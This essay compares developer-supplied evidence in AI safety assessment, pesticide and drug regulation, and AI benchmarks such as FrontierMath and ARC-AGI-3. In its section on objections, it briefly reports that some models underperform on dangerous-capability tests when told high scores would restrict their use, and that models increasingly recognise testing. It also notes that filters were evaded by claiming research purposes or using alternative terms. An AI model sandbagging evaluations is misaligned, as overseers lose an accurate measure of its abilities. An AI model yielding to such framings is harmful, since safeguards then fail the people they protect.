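Bengio and colleagues narrowed the scope of their report partly to complement the broader assessment work of the United Nations' Independent International Scientific Panel on AI. The General Assembly established the panel in August 2025, with 40 members who serve in a personal capacity. No more than two may share a nationality or affiliation, and all must disclose conflicts of interest. These rules for choosing people would work well alongside the star and the six points, which concern the choice and labelling of sources. Bengio and colleagues print the affiliations of their writers and advisers but no declarations of interest beside them, and an affiliation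 does not show whether someone has a consulting contract or a shareholding.

### Following one claim to its sources

In the executive summary of the 2026 edition, Bengio and colleagues write that several developers released new models with additional safeguards in 2025 because they could not rule out that the models would help novices develop biological or chemical weapons. The summary gives no references, so it has no stars either. Readers who want the source of the claim have to turn to the section on biological and chemical risks.

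The same claim there has five references, and all five have a star. Two are Anthropic's system cards for Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 (one document) and for Claude Sonnet 4.5. Two are OpenAI's system cards for ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5. The fifth concerns Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Deep Think. A box in the section describes what each company decided:

- OpenAI treated ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5-Thinking, the version of GPT-5 that reasons at length, as "High capability". In OpenAI's own framework, this label is for models that could amplify existing routes to severe harm. The company called the decision precautionary, because it lacked definitive evidence.
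- Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under AI Safety Level 3, a stricter set of safeguards than it had used for any earlier model. Its tests had not shown definitively that the model had reached the relevant threshold, but the company could not rule out that further tests would.
- At Google DeepMind, Gemini 2.5 Deep Think set off an early warning for chemical and biological risk, and the company added safeguards.

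The three companies made separate decisions under different policies. OpenAI and Anthropic acted because they were uncertain. Google DeepMind responded to an alert, and the box does not mention whether it had also failed to rule anything out. The summary's single sentence makes the companies' reasons sound more alike than they were.

Company documents are nonetheless good evidence for the claim as worded, which concerns what developers did and the reason they gave. A developer is the best source for its own stated reason, and five documents from three competitors are unlikely to be just one company's marketing. The documents do not establish the stronger claim that the models can help a novice make a weapon, though readers could easily take the sentence that way. A company may be unable to rule out a danger because the model did alarmingly well in a good test, or because the company had no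 test that could settle the question, so even a developer that hardly tested at all could truthfully make the same statement.

Uplift studies test whether AI gives novices real help by comparing how well one group does with an AI model and another does without it, usually with only the internet. Bengio and colleagues call the evidence from these studies mixed. In a recent study, models without the relevant safeguards provided substantial help on tasks that stand in for acquiring a biological weapon. Earlier studies found no effect or a small one, generally not statistically significant. Those studies were small, their participants may not have been representative, and the models they tested soon became outdated.

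The recent study's source is reference 33*, Anthropic's system card. The text calls it "a recently published real-world uplift study" without naming the company. Readers who know what the star means can tell that the only uplift study with a large effect comes from a developer, but those who have forgotten the note at the head of the reference list, after more than 150 pages of text, may take the study for independent research. Adding the words "in a study by Anthropic" would have avoided this.

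The section's main chart compares AI systems with human experts on tests related to biological and chemical weapons. The best systems now approach or exceed expert performance on a range of these tests. The chart's four sources are also company documents, from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, and all have stars. Only 18 of the section's 81 sources come from companies, but these include the sources for the largest uplift effect, the comparison with experts and the safeguards decisions. A count of stars doesn't show this because it gives each reference the same weight.

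Some of the evidence comes from outside the companies. An unstarred study found that OpenAI's o3 did better than 94% of experts at troubleshooting virology laboratory procedures. This supports the companies' general picture, although answering questions about a procedure is easier than carrying it out.

Most of the caution also comes from unstarred sources. Bengio and colleagues cite three of them for the view that novices would still struggle to get equipment and regulated materials and to carry out complex procedures. They cite two more to show that researchers got past models' filters, for instance by claiming a legitimate research purpose or using alternative terms. They add that many of the safeguards have not been thoroughly tested, and that evaluators publish their results in varying detail or withhold them as sensitive.

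Another box explains why more outsiders do not do this research. A study that measures how much an AI model helps people make a weapon could break national security laws or the treaties on biological and chemical weapons, and its results could be dangerous to publish. Researchers therefore use harmless substitutes, such as growing low-risk bacteria. Governments classify much of the other relevant data. So outsiders could not simply repeat the companies' tests, even with every detail.

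The body of the 2026 edition adds details a careful reader would want, including the companies' different reasons, the mixed results and the obstacles to independent work. The summary keeps one of these qualifications, that it is hard to know how much the material barriers still hold people back. It does not say that the safeguards claim comes entirely from developers. Other passages in the opening pages do identify such sources. For example, they attribute findings on cyber misuse to "security analyses by AI companies", which tells readers where the findings come from even if they never see a star.

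### How the assessment followed the companies

Earlier editions show the dependence on developers more clearly. In May 2024, Bengio found no strong evidence that current AI systems could support the development of biological weapons. The few available studies did not clearly show that AI made pathogens easier to obtain than the internet already did. In January 2025, Bengio reported new experiments in which an AI system sometimes produced better plans for making biological weapons than human experts with internet access did. He also reported that one company had raised its own rating of its best model's biological risk from "low" to "medium". A year later, the summary's main news on the subject was that companies had decided to add safeguards.

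Both full editions include a developer's judgement of its own model among the chief signs that the risk has grown. This may be right, because the developers test their models before anyone else does and had an obvious commercial reason not to add safeguards that make a product less convenient. But a warning can also advertise a powerful model. The assessors can say with confidence only that three companies became more worried, or at least more cautious. Treating this as evidence separate from the test results that caused the worry would count the same tests twice.

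### Objections to the evidence

Critics can object to how heavily any such assessment relies on the companies it is assessing, but part of the reply is that the alternatives are poor. Bengio describes an information gap between what AI companies know about their systems and what governments and outside researchers know. Companies share little, especially before a release, and give both commercial and safety reasons. Without company sources, a report would have had almost nothing on the tests behind the 2025 safeguards. This is a good reason to include the material, but it doesn't settle how much weight the material should get. The six points don't help much with that either, since none of them covers the producer's interests.

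A more technical objection is that tests before release are a weak guide to what happens afterwards. Bengio and colleagues agree, and call the difference an "evaluation gap". Scores on fixed tests often overstate how useful a system is in practice, because real tasks are messier and a model may have seen the test questions during training. Scores can also be too low. Testers may fail to bring out everything a model can do, and some models score lower on tests of dangerous abilities when told that a high score would restrict their use. Models also now recognise more often that they are being tested. The star does not help here, because an independent laboratory that uses the same kind of test will run into the same problems.

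The report's choice of subject further limits the evidence available. The 2025 edition covered bias, privacy, copyright and the environment as well as the risks of the most advanced systems. For 2026, Bengio and colleagues covered only "emerging risks", which arise at the frontier of what AI can do, where they said understanding is weakest and careful assessment most useful. They acknowledge that the evidence on some of these risks consists of modelling, laboratory studies and theory. The narrower scope probably also increases the share of company sources, because outside researchers have had years to study bias but only months to study the newest models.

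The delay between the evidence cutoff and publication is another weakness, and no rule on sources can remove it. The 2026 edition was published in February but includes evidence only up to the start of December 2025. A year earlier, the o3 announcement came during a gap of about the same length, and Bengio had to cover it in a note that went through none of the review stages he describes for the rest of the text.

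## Glyphosate and antidepressants: what happens when manufacturers supply the studies

The *International AI Safety Report* uses company results because often nobody else has any. Drug and pesticide regulators use company studies by design. A company that wants to sell a new medicine or weedkiller normally has to pay for the safety studies and submit them to the regulator, which then decides whether the product may go on sale.

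One reason manufacturers supply the studies is cost. A full set of animal studies takes years, and it seems fair that the company should pay for them, since it will keep the profits. Another reason is the burden of proof. If the company has to show that its product is safe, people do not have to be exposed to it while government scientists look for evidence of harm. Independent researchers could hardly do the work in time, because few people outside the company can get a product before it goes on sale.

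*Glyphosate* (Perron and Bloem, 2018), a reply to public comments, describes how the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) checks studies supplied by pesticide companies. Regulations specify which studies a company must submit, and official guidelines set out how to perform them. The laboratory has to follow Good Laboratory Practice, a set of rules on record-keeping and quality control, and government inspectors visit from time to time. Its report must include all the individual data, so most reports run to well over a thousand pages. EPA scientists then write their own evaluation of the study, and colleagues review that evaluation.

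### Two verdicts on glyphosate

Glyphosate is the active ingredient of Roundup and the most widely used weedkiller in the world. In March 2015 the International Agency for Research on Cancer (IARC), part of the World Health Organization, classified it as "probably carcinogenic to humans". IARC found limited evidence of cancer in people, sufficient evidence in laboratory animals, and strong evidence that glyphosate can damage DNA and cause oxidative stress, a chemical imbalance that harms cells. Later that year, the European Food Safety Authority (EFSA) concluded that glyphosate was unlikely to cause cancer in humans. The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) also considers it "not likely to be carcinogenic to humans".

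IARC uses publicly available evidence, while EFSA and the EPA also use unpublished company studies. But IARC also relied mostly on company studies for its animal evidence, so that part of the dispute does not divide independent science from industry science. *Glyphosate toxicity and carcinogenicity* (Tarazona, Court-Marques and colleagues, 2017) identifies only one published long-term rat study of glyphosate on its own, which showed no significant increase in tumours. IARC's other animal evidence came from six company studies, which it knew from summaries published by regulators. EFSA had the original reports of those studies and accepted five more studies.

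IARC's "sufficient evidence" in animals therefore came largely from studies that manufacturers had paid for. A company's study can be evidence against its product if outsiders can see enough of the data to judge the study.

IARC and EFSA had the same studies of cancer in people, so their disagreement about this evidence was a matter of judgement. Some studies that compared patients with healthy people linked glyphosate to non-Hodgkin lymphoma, a cancer of the immune system, but research that followed a large group over time did not confirm the link. IARC called the human evidence limited, and most of EFSA's experts called it very limited.

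Tarazona and colleagues work at EFSA or at Germany's Federal Institute for Risk Assessment and took part in the European assessment, so they are defending their own work. They also compared 53 pesticides that both IARC and the EU had classified, and rated 29 classifications as equivalent, 14 as stricter in the EU and 11 as stricter at IARC. (These figures add up to 54, so one of them must be slightly wrong.) If company studies regularly misled EU regulators, one would expect the EU to be more lenient than IARC more often than this. However, eight of IARC's 11 stricter ratings come from its recent reviews, so the pattern may be changing.

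### Counting the DNA tests

IARC and the EPA differ most sharply on genotoxicity, or damage to DNA. In *How did the US EPA and IARC reach diametrically opposed conclusions*, Benbrook (2019) counted the tests that the two bodies had cited and sorted them by source. Pesticide companies had commissioned 95 of them, and one was positive. Another 122 came from the published literature, and 89 were positive (73%).

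| What the laboratories tested | Positive company tests | Positive published tests |
|---|---|---|
| Glyphosate alone | 1 of 52 (2%) | 35 of 52 (67%) |
| Commercial products containing glyphosate | 0 of 43 (0%) | 49 of 65 (75%) |
| Glyphosate alone, leaving out bacterial tests and tests for direct DNA damage | 1 of 27 (4%) | 12 of 21 (57%) |

IARC's main tables contain 118 tests, 83 of them positive. The EPA cited 51 of the 118. It gave little weight to the 24 that were on commercial products, because its assessment was about glyphosate itself. According to Benbrook, the EPA took full account of only 27 of the 118 tests.

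Part of the gap between company and published tests comes from the kinds of test each group chose. Of the 95 company tests, 51 were cheap tests on bacteria, which glyphosate almost always passes. The EPA requires only one such test per active ingredient. Several companies sell glyphosate and needed their own studies, but Benbrook doubts the scientific value of repeating this test dozens of times. University researchers often chose tests for direct DNA damage, which accounted for 23 of their 35 positive results on glyphosate alone. The gap is still large in the last row of the table, which leaves out both kinds of test, but that row includes only 48 tests.

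The difference could have other explanations. Benbrook counted a test as positive if it gave a statistically significant response at one or more doses, so a test with many doses had more chances to produce a false positive. Company scientists sometimes saw a response but classified the test as negative, for example because the dose was excessive or had poisoned the cells in some other way. One would have to read each report to tell whether that was sound toxicology or a convenient excuse. University researchers may also leave negative results unpublished. Benbrook acknowledges that nobody knows how many tests either group carried out and never released. His counts show that an assessor's choice of literature largely determined the answer, but they do not show which literature was closer to the truth.

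Benbrook also has a stake in the matter. He declares that he has been an expert witness since September 2016 for people suing over glyphosate and non-Hodgkin lymphoma, and that their lawyers had no role in the paper. A charitable trust supported the work through a grant to a children's health organisation. Over his career he has received money from government agencies, campaigning groups, pesticide manufacturers and the organic food industry. The journal obtained ten reviews, far more than usual, and one reviewer recommended rejection. Benbrook published the full list of tests, so readers can check his counts without relying on his word.

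The EPA replied briefly in Perron (2020), *Glyphosate*, a memo on 65 studies that members of the public had sent in. Perron wrote that Benbrook's tables had yielded one study to re-examine, a cell-culture study that the EPA had earlier set aside as irrelevant and now accepted as relevant. In that study, glyphosate alone affected only hormone activity, and the effect did not increase with the dose. None of the 65 studies changed the EPA's assessment. The memo's entry on Benbrook does not address the difference between 2% and 67%.

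Perron and Bloem had answered similar criticism more fully before Benbrook's paper appeared. They wrote that the EPA had also searched the published literature, but had excluded DNA tests on worms, fish, reptiles and plants as irrelevant to people. It had used 15 animal cancer studies, while IARC had used eight (Tarazona and colleagues count seven). They also called the EPA's process more transparent, because the EPA had an outside panel review its draft in public, whereas IARC's experts deliberate in private.

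But the company studies are proprietary, and the EPA is not allowed to post them. Members of the public can request copies after signing a statement that they do not work for a pesticide producer. Outsiders can follow the EPA's discussion more easily than IARC's, but have more trouble seeing the studies themselves.

### Hazard, risk and the choice of studies

IARC and the EPA also answered different questions. IARC judges hazard, or whether something can cause cancer under some circumstances. The EPA judges risk, or how much cancer to expect at the exposures people actually have. IARC's own rules, which Bayer's *EPA and Other Regulators' Assessments of IARC* quotes, allow it to name a hazard even when the present risk is very low. (Bayer now owns Monsanto, the original maker of Roundup.)

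In 2016 a joint panel of the World Health Organization and the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization could not rule out that glyphosate causes cancer in mice at very high doses, but it considered glyphosate unlikely to pose a cancer risk to people through their diet.

The EPA had looked mainly at traces of glyphosate in food. IARC also considered farm workers, who can get much larger amounts of a commercial product on their skin. These products contain other ingredients that help glyphosate enter plant cells. In the cell tests that Benbrook lists, the products did the same damage as pure glyphosate at concentrations roughly 20 to 300 times lower. Benbrook concedes that IARC would probably not have called glyphosate "probably carcinogenic" if it had accepted limits like those of the EPA and EFSA. This concession is more credible because it is awkward for a plaintiffs' witness to make.

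IARC and EFSA disagreed because EFSA considered five additional animal studies, assessed glyphosate separately from the commercial products, and judged ambiguous results differently. The distinction between hazard and risk does not explain the disagreement because, as Tarazona and colleagues point out, EFSA also assessed hazard, using a United Nations system whose definitions of "limited" and "sufficient" evidence are close to IARC's.

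Isolating the effect of source selection would require giving the same experts the same question twice, once with the company studies and once without. Nobody has done this for glyphosate. On the available evidence, source selection probably mattered a great deal for the DNA tests, somewhat for the animal studies and hardly at all for the human studies.

The official US position may still change. Benbrook, Mesnage and Sawyer (2023) report that in 2022 a US appeals court threw out the EPA's assessment of glyphosate's risks to human health. The EPA expects to publish a new assessment by the end of 2026. According to National Law Review's *EPA and HHS Announce New Scientific Partnership to Strengthen Glyphosate Review* (2026), the new assessment will cover commercial products and exposure at work, which would bring the EPA's question closer to IARC's.

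Company influence also reached the published literature. In December 2025 a journal retracted a well-known review from 2000 that found glyphosate safe. Gorge News Center's *MAHA Pushes Glyphosate Ban as EPA Nears New Safety Review* (2026) attributes the retraction to the discovery that Monsanto had ghostwritten the review. Borgert, Abdollahi and colleagues (2026), in *Retraction of the Landmark Glyphosate Safety Publication by Williams, Kroes and Munro*, want the journal to reverse the retraction. If Monsanto did ghostwrite the review, readers treated a company's work as independent for 25 years because it had appeared in a journal under other people's names.

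### The missing antidepressant trials

With antidepressants, the files that companies gave the regulator were more reliable than the journals. To use a trial in support of a new drug, a company has to register the trial with the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) beforehand and submit the results, good or bad. In *Selective Publication of Antidepressant Trials and Its Influence on Apparent Efficacy*, Turner, Matthews and colleagues (2008) obtained the FDA's reviews of 74 trials of 12 antidepressants, with 12,564 patients, and searched the journals for the same trials.

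The FDA had judged 38 of the 74 trials positive (51%), and journals had published all but one of those. The other 36 were negative or questionable:

- 22 never appeared in a journal.
- 11 appeared in a form that, in the opinion of Turner and colleagues, made the outcome look positive.
- 3 appeared as what they were.

A doctor who read every published trial would therefore have found 51, of which 48 (94%) seemed positive. The drugs' average effect was 32% larger in the journals than in the FDA's files, and the difference ranged from 11% to 69% for individual drugs. Turner and colleagues could not tell whether the companies had failed to submit the negative trials to journals or the editors had rejected them.

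Companies had supplied the evidence for both glyphosate and antidepressants, so an assessor who trusted only peer-reviewed papers would have seen the more misleading part of it. The FDA knew which antidepressant trials existed and what each was supposed to measure before anyone knew the results. No regulator had a comparable list of glyphosate studies, so Benbrook could not say how many were missing.

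### Does sponsorship change the result?

Antidepressants might not be typical of company research. Cochrane's *Industry sponsorship and research outcome* (Lundh et al., 2017) combined 75 papers that compared company-sponsored studies of drugs and medical devices with other studies. It reports the differences as risk ratios. A ratio of 1 means no difference, and a ratio of 1.27 means that an outcome was 27% more common among sponsored studies.

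| Outcome | Risk ratio (95% confidence interval) | Papers |
|---|---|---|
| Favourable result on whether the product works | 1.27 (1.17 to 1.37) | 25 |
| Favourable result on harms | 1.37 (0.64 to 2.93) | 4 |
| Favourable overall conclusion | 1.34 (1.19 to 1.51) | 29 |
| Conclusion agrees with the study's own results | 0.83 (0.70 to 0.98) | 6 |

Lundh and colleagues rate the quality of the evidence as moderate for effectiveness, low for conclusions and very low for harms. The confidence interval for harms is so wide that sponsorship could make a large difference in either direction. This limits how well the review can be applied to safety testing, which is mainly concerned with harms.

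Poor technique does not seem to be the cause. Lundh and colleagues found no difference between sponsored and other studies on standard quality checks such as whether researchers assigned patients to treatments at random, concealed the assignments and followed everyone up. Sponsored studies did better on blinding, which means keeping patients or researchers from knowing who receives which treatment (risk ratio 1.25). Lundh and colleagues concluded that the standard checks cannot explain the industry bias.

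A study can pass all those checks and still favour the sponsor. For example, a company can compare its drug with too low a dose of a rival drug, or choose a measure on which its own is likely to do well. A less troubling explanation for favourable results is that companies pay for trials of drugs they already have good reason to believe in. The risk ratios don't show which explanation is right, but they give assessors some reason for caution even when they find no flaw in a sponsored study. This applies especially to the conclusion, which readers should compare with the results.

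### Remedies and how well they work

Trial registration is the most direct remedy for missing results. A sponsor enters a trial and its main outcome in a public register before the first patient joins, so outsiders can later ask what happened to the trial. Leading medical journals began to require this in 2005, and a 2007 US law extended the requirement.

Turner, Cipriani and colleagues (2022) repeated the antidepressant study for newer drugs. Journals had reported all 15 positive trials in agreement with the FDA's verdict, but only seven of the 15 negative ones (47%), compared with three of 36 in the 2008 study. Reporting has improved, but more than half of the negative trials were still unpublished or reported misleadingly. The number of trials is small, and public criticism over the same years may have improved reporting as much as the trial registers did.

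Giving the regulator the full data lets it reject a bad study or reinterpret a good one. When EFSA reviewed the glyphosate reports, it excluded one company study because the mice had probably had a viral infection and another because of deficiencies in how the laboratory carried it out. A published summary might not have revealed either problem. But somebody has to read the thousand pages, and full data from the submitted studies cannot show whether there were others.

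GLP rules date from the late 1970s, after US inspectors discovered that a large contract laboratory was faking test results. Inspections and detailed records make such fraud harder, but they don't ensure that a study is well designed or fairly interpreted. Both studies that EFSA excluded had followed GLP. *Novel strategies and new tools to curtail the health effects of pesticides*, a commentary that Benbrook co-wrote, criticizes regulators for giving little weight to sound studies from laboratories that do not follow GLP, which include most university laboratories. EFSA did accept a 1981 rat study that did not comply with GLP, but a company had sponsored that one too.

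The EU has since given its food regulator, EFSA, the kind of list that the FDA had. Article 32b of the EU's food law (reproduced by EU Monitor) requires EFSA to keep a database of company-commissioned studies that began after 27 March 2021. Under EFSA's *Process and responsibilities for study notification of pesticide dossiers* (2023), companies must notify EFSA of each study before its starting date. A company must give a justification if it notifies a study late, withdraws one, leaves a notified study out of its application or submits one that it never notified. Laboratories in the EU must also notify EFSA of their studies, so it can compare the two lists.

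This should work well against selective submission, but there is little evidence yet on whether it does. Regulators reassess a pesticide only every 10 to 15 years, and the studies in the glyphosate file go back to 1981, so it will be a long time before most files consist of studies that companies had to notify. Notification also doesn't stop a company from choosing an easy test, so a file could still contain dozens of bacterial tests, all properly notified.

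### What carries over to AI testing

Notification looks like the easiest of these remedies to copy. Before starting a test meant to support a release, an AI developer could tell an outside body which model version and harness it will use and how many runs it plans. That body's register would then show how many attempts the developer made before reporting a pass. It would also discourage developers from testing several versions and submitting only the best to a public leaderboard.

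The rule would need careful limits, though. Toxicology studies are slow, expensive and easy to count, while an AI company may run thousands of small tests in a week, many of them only to check whether the test works. The company also usually runs them on its own computers, so an assessor has no outside laboratory's list to compare with the company's.

Giving assessors the full data would also work well for AI assessments. An assessor with every transcript from a test can see whether a model failed because it lacked the ability, because it refused or because the software crashed. Inspections could confirm that the transcripts are complete. Both measures would require developers to give up some secrecy, and transcripts from tests on weapons may be dangerous to share.

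Fixed protocols are harder to transfer to AI. Two laboratories that follow the same official guideline for a mouse study will run it in much the same way, and regulators in many countries accept the result. AI has many benchmarks but few standard harnesses for running them. An official protocol would make results comparable, but unlike a mouse-study guideline, it would need frequent revision as models learned to pass it.

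The largest difference is that AI products change quickly. EFSA could consider a rat study from 1981 alongside one from 2009 because glyphosate had remained the same chemical. AI developers replace their models within months and may adjust them after release, so even a perfect study soon describes a model that few people use. As in the dispute over commercial weedkillers, the version tested may also differ from the version used. A developer may test a model on its own, while customers use it with search tools, added instructions and filters. These additions can make the model safer or more dangerous, so an assessor needs to know which version the test covered.

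Finally, pesticide and drug companies need permission to sell their products. If a company leaves out a notified study without good reason, the EU can delay its application until the company submits it. In most countries an AI developer needs no such permission to release a model, so there is usually no application to delay. Some new laws do require developers to disclose safety information.

Courts can also impose penalties, but these too can change. Bayer has faced tens of thousands of lawsuits from Roundup users. Inside Retail's *How has the US changed course on pesticides?* reports that in June 2026 the US Supreme Court ruled seven to two that users cannot sue the company under state law for leaving a cancer warning off the label. The decision makes Americans more dependent on the EPA's judgement of the studies, and therefore on manufacturers sending it complete evidence.

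## FrontierMath and ARC-AGI-3: developer scores and evaluators' own runs

Pesticide regulators judge a company's animal study from its records because repeating the study would take years. Repeating an AI benchmark is much quicker. An outside organisation with the questions and access to the model can run the test and compare its score with the developer's. Sometimes the scores are far apart, and it is often hard to tell why. The organisation may also have ties to the developer. Both problems arose with FrontierMath, a set of hard mathematics problems.

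Epoch AI, a non-profit research organisation, introduced FrontierMath in November 2024. More than 60 mathematicians wrote the problems, which were new and unpublished so that models could not have seen them in training. Fortune (2025) reported that models such as OpenAI's GPT-4 and Google's Gemini scored less than 2%.

### How OpenAI's role became known

On 20 December 2024 OpenAI announced o3, a model that reasons at length before it answers, and said it had scored just over 25% on FrontierMath. The same day, Epoch disclosed that OpenAI had supported the benchmark. That day's version of the FrontierMath paper thanked OpenAI in a single sentence, as bruce pointed out on the Effective Altruism Forum in *bruce's shortform*.

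The arrangement became widely known in January 2025, when an Epoch contractor with the username Meemi posted *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI* on the forum LessWrong. Meemi believed most contractors had expected that the questions and answers would stay private and that only Epoch would run the test. Some of the paper's named authors had apparently not known who was funding the work. Meemi had also heard second-hand that OpenAI held the problems and answers. Epoch's Tamay Besiroglu confirmed that OpenAI had access to much of the material. According to *AI benchmarking organization criticized for waiting to disclose funding from OpenAI* (2025), the two organisations had a "verbal agreement" that OpenAI would not train on the material.

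Epoch then published the terms in Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark*:

- OpenAI commissioned 300 problems and owns them. It has the problems and their solutions, except for the solutions to a held-out set of 50.
- Epoch may test any company's models on the problems and publish the results, but needs OpenAI's written permission to share the problems with anyone else.
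- Epoch also needed permission to name OpenAI in public. It asked before the November launch and received permission shortly before the o3 announcement.

The contract had not stopped Epoch from telling contributors that an AI company was paying for the work, and Epoch conceded that it should have done so more systematically. Epoch was still finalising the held-out set in January, so the set could not have been used to check the score OpenAI announced in December. OpenAI said it had not used FrontierMath data to guide o3's development, which may well be true, but outsiders had no way to check.

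Epoch AI promised to tell future contributors about industry funding and data access before they take part, and to disclose both publicly from the start. When it publishes results for OpenAI's models, it now often states what OpenAI can see. The benchmark has also had funders besides OpenAI. According to Epoch AI, the technology investor Nat Friedman funded a pilot, and its *Support us* page lists a $70,000 grant in March 2025 from the foundation Coefficient Giving for improvements to FrontierMath.

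### Why o3 scored 25% and then 10%

OpenAI released o3 to the public in April 2025. Epoch tested it and got about 10%.

Epoch AI's notes to *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* give three possible reasons for the difference: OpenAI might have run o3 with a more powerful internal harness, given it more compute per problem, or tested it on a different set of problems. Epoch had no part in OpenAI's tests, so it could not tell which was right. OpenAI had also changed the model in the meantime.

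Chance is unlikely to explain the gap between OpenAI's 25% and Epoch's 10%. The standard error of a score p on n problems is √(p(1 − p)/n). If OpenAI used the 180 problems that were ready in November 2024, its score has a standard error of 3.2 percentage points. Epoch's score, on 290 problems, has a standard error of 1.8 points. The 15-point gap is about four times the combined standard error of 3.7 points.

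The choice of problems could explain part of the gap but not all of it. A quarter of the original 180 problems is 45. If Epoch's larger set contained all 180 and o3 failed all 110 new problems, it would still have solved 45 of 290, or 15.5%, which is well above 10%.

There is better evidence that computing power affected the score. OpenAI had said in December that the 25% came from running o3 with a great deal of computing power, and its chart also included a lower figure close to the one Epoch later found. The change of model probably mattered too. OpenAI's staff described the April version as tuned for speed and everyday use, but outsiders could not measure the effect because OpenAI never released the December version. Outsiders also do not know how much OpenAI's harness contributed.

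So the 25% may have been an accurate score for a model and set-up that customers could not buy. An assessment body describing the released o3 should have used Epoch's 10%.

### Did OpenAI's access raise its scores?

The held-out problems allow a partial check, because a model trained on the answers should do better on the problems OpenAI holds than on those it doesn't. Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* explains that, by the time of GPT-5.4, OpenAI had all 290 problems in Tiers 1–3, the easier part of the benchmark, and the solutions to 237 of them. OpenAI also had 28 of the 48 problems in Tier 4, the hardest part, with solutions. Epoch had published the same comparison for two earlier models in *FrontierMath Tier 4* and *New record on FrontierMath Tier 4*.

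| Model | Solved of the 28 Tier 4 problems OpenAI holds | Solved of the 20 held out |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 Pro, two runs combined | 3 (11%) | 5 (25%) |
| GPT-5.2 Pro | 5 (18%) | 10 (50%) |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | 7 (25%) | 11 (55%) |

In Tier 4, all three models did worse on the problems OpenAI could see, which is the opposite of what cheating would produce. In Tiers 1–3 the difference was reversed, with GPT-5.4 Pro solving 52% of the problems whose solutions OpenAI had and 42% of the others. Epoch AI says neither of GPT-5.4 Pro's differences is statistically significant.

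This is only partly reassuring. The held-out Tier 4 problems may be easier, and the three rows are not independent, since newer models tend to solve the same problems as older ones and a few more. Comparing OpenAI's models with its competitors' on both groups of problems would be a better test, because competitors have access to neither group. The figures also come from later models, so they can't be used to determine what happened with o3.

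### The corrected problems and Astra's 97.6%

Epoch's own runs had a different weakness because many of the problems contained errors. In May 2026, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* carried a notice that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. Epoch released a corrected version on 12 June. *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* reports that Epoch corrected 135 of the original 350 problems and removed another 12, for a total of 42%. Of the 50 problems in Tier 4, it corrected 12 and removed seven.

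A wrong answer key marks a correct solution as a failure, so earlier scores were probably too low, whoever ran the test. Epoch's independence from OpenAI could not have prevented this. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reported much higher scores on the corrected set, with Anthropic's Fable 5 in the lead, but some of that increase came from better answer keys rather than better models. A chart that joined scores from the two versions would exaggerate how fast AI improved.

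In September, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on the corrected Tier 4, which matches solving 40 of 41 problems. The other two of the 43 remaining problems are public and do not count towards the score.

It is less clear who ran the test. The score appears in OpenAI's announcement of 3 September, *GPT-6 Astra*. OpenAI says in a general note there that it ran the evaluations of its GPT models in its own research environment or through its public interface, which would make the score a developer-supplied result. But OpenAI held only 28 of the Tier 4 problems before the correction, and a single run can't produce 97.6% on so few (27 of 28 is 96.4%). For the corrected set, Epoch AI says OpenAI has exclusive access to "a subset of the benchmark". Unless that subset is larger than before, Epoch must have run or marked at least part of the test. It tested GPT-5.4 before that model's release, so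 it may well have done the same with Astra.

Epoch's newest benchmark avoids the issue of who holds the solutions, because nobody had any when it began. For *FrontierMath Erdős*, Adamczewski and Bloom selected 68 conjectures still open in August 2026. A model has to prove or disprove each one in Lean, a computer language that lets software check every step of a proof. Every model has a budget of $300 per problem. Astra solved two problems, or 3%.

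This protection will weaken as people publish solutions. In *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős*, Epoch AI proposes removing problems that someone solved before a model's training data ended, and comparing all models on the rest.

### Two scores for Astra on ARC-AGI-3

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of simple turn-based computer games without instructions, so the player has to work out the rules and the goal by trying things. The non-profit ARC Prize Foundation built it and tested about 500 members of the public to see how many moves people need. A model's score depends on how many moves it makes compared with them. Using fewer moves than people earns no bonus, and later levels count for more, as The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* explains. A score of 60% therefore doesn't mean the model finished 60% of the games.

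On 3 September 2026, the day Astra launched, ARC Prize published two headline scores for the model in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*: 62.7% with the Standard harness and 99.9% with the Provider Adapter harness. ARC Prize ran the model both ways, so both are third-party results, although OpenAI designed the features the Provider Adapter harness uses. The foundation also published the score and cost at each level of reasoning effort, a setting for how much the model thinks before it acts. The table rounds the costs to the nearest hundred dollars.

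| Reasoning effort | Score, Standard | Score, Provider Adapter | Cost, Standard | Cost, Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | $49,800 | $23,500 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | $38,200 | $21,300 |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | $48,100 | $19,300 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | $40,700 | $18,800 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% | $37,300 | $18,100 |
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,100 | $17,300 |

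The harnesses differ in what the model retains between moves. Under the Standard harness, Astra plays through a minimal interface, and the only reasoning it keeps is what it writes in its notes. The Provider Adapter harness also keeps its private reasoning, in a form that the testers can't read. When the record of a game grows too long, OpenAI's system condenses it into a summary, a step called compaction. With this better memory, Astra did almost equally well at every level of effort, faster and for less money.

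ARC Prize considers the Standard score the right one for comparing companies because every model gets the same interface. It also believes that a generally intelligent system should be able to solve the games on those terms. When ARC-AGI-3 appeared in March 2026, the foundation barred custom harnesses from the official leaderboard because it wanted to measure the model's intelligence, not the human ingenuity behind the software around it. Such software can greatly raise a model's score. Claude Opus 4.6 reached 97.1% on one known game with a hand-built harness, while it and other leading models scored below 1% on the full test at the time.

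OpenAI argued for the other method in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), published five weeks before Astra's launch. Its staff had looked into the low score of an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, and found that the official harness discarded Sol's private reasoning after every move, so the model had to work out the game again each time. The harness also deleted the oldest messages once the record passed 175,000 characters. OpenAI trains its models to keep their reasoning and sells them that way. When its staff switched on retained reasoning and compaction, Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, a larger proportional change than the one between o3's two FrontierMath scores.

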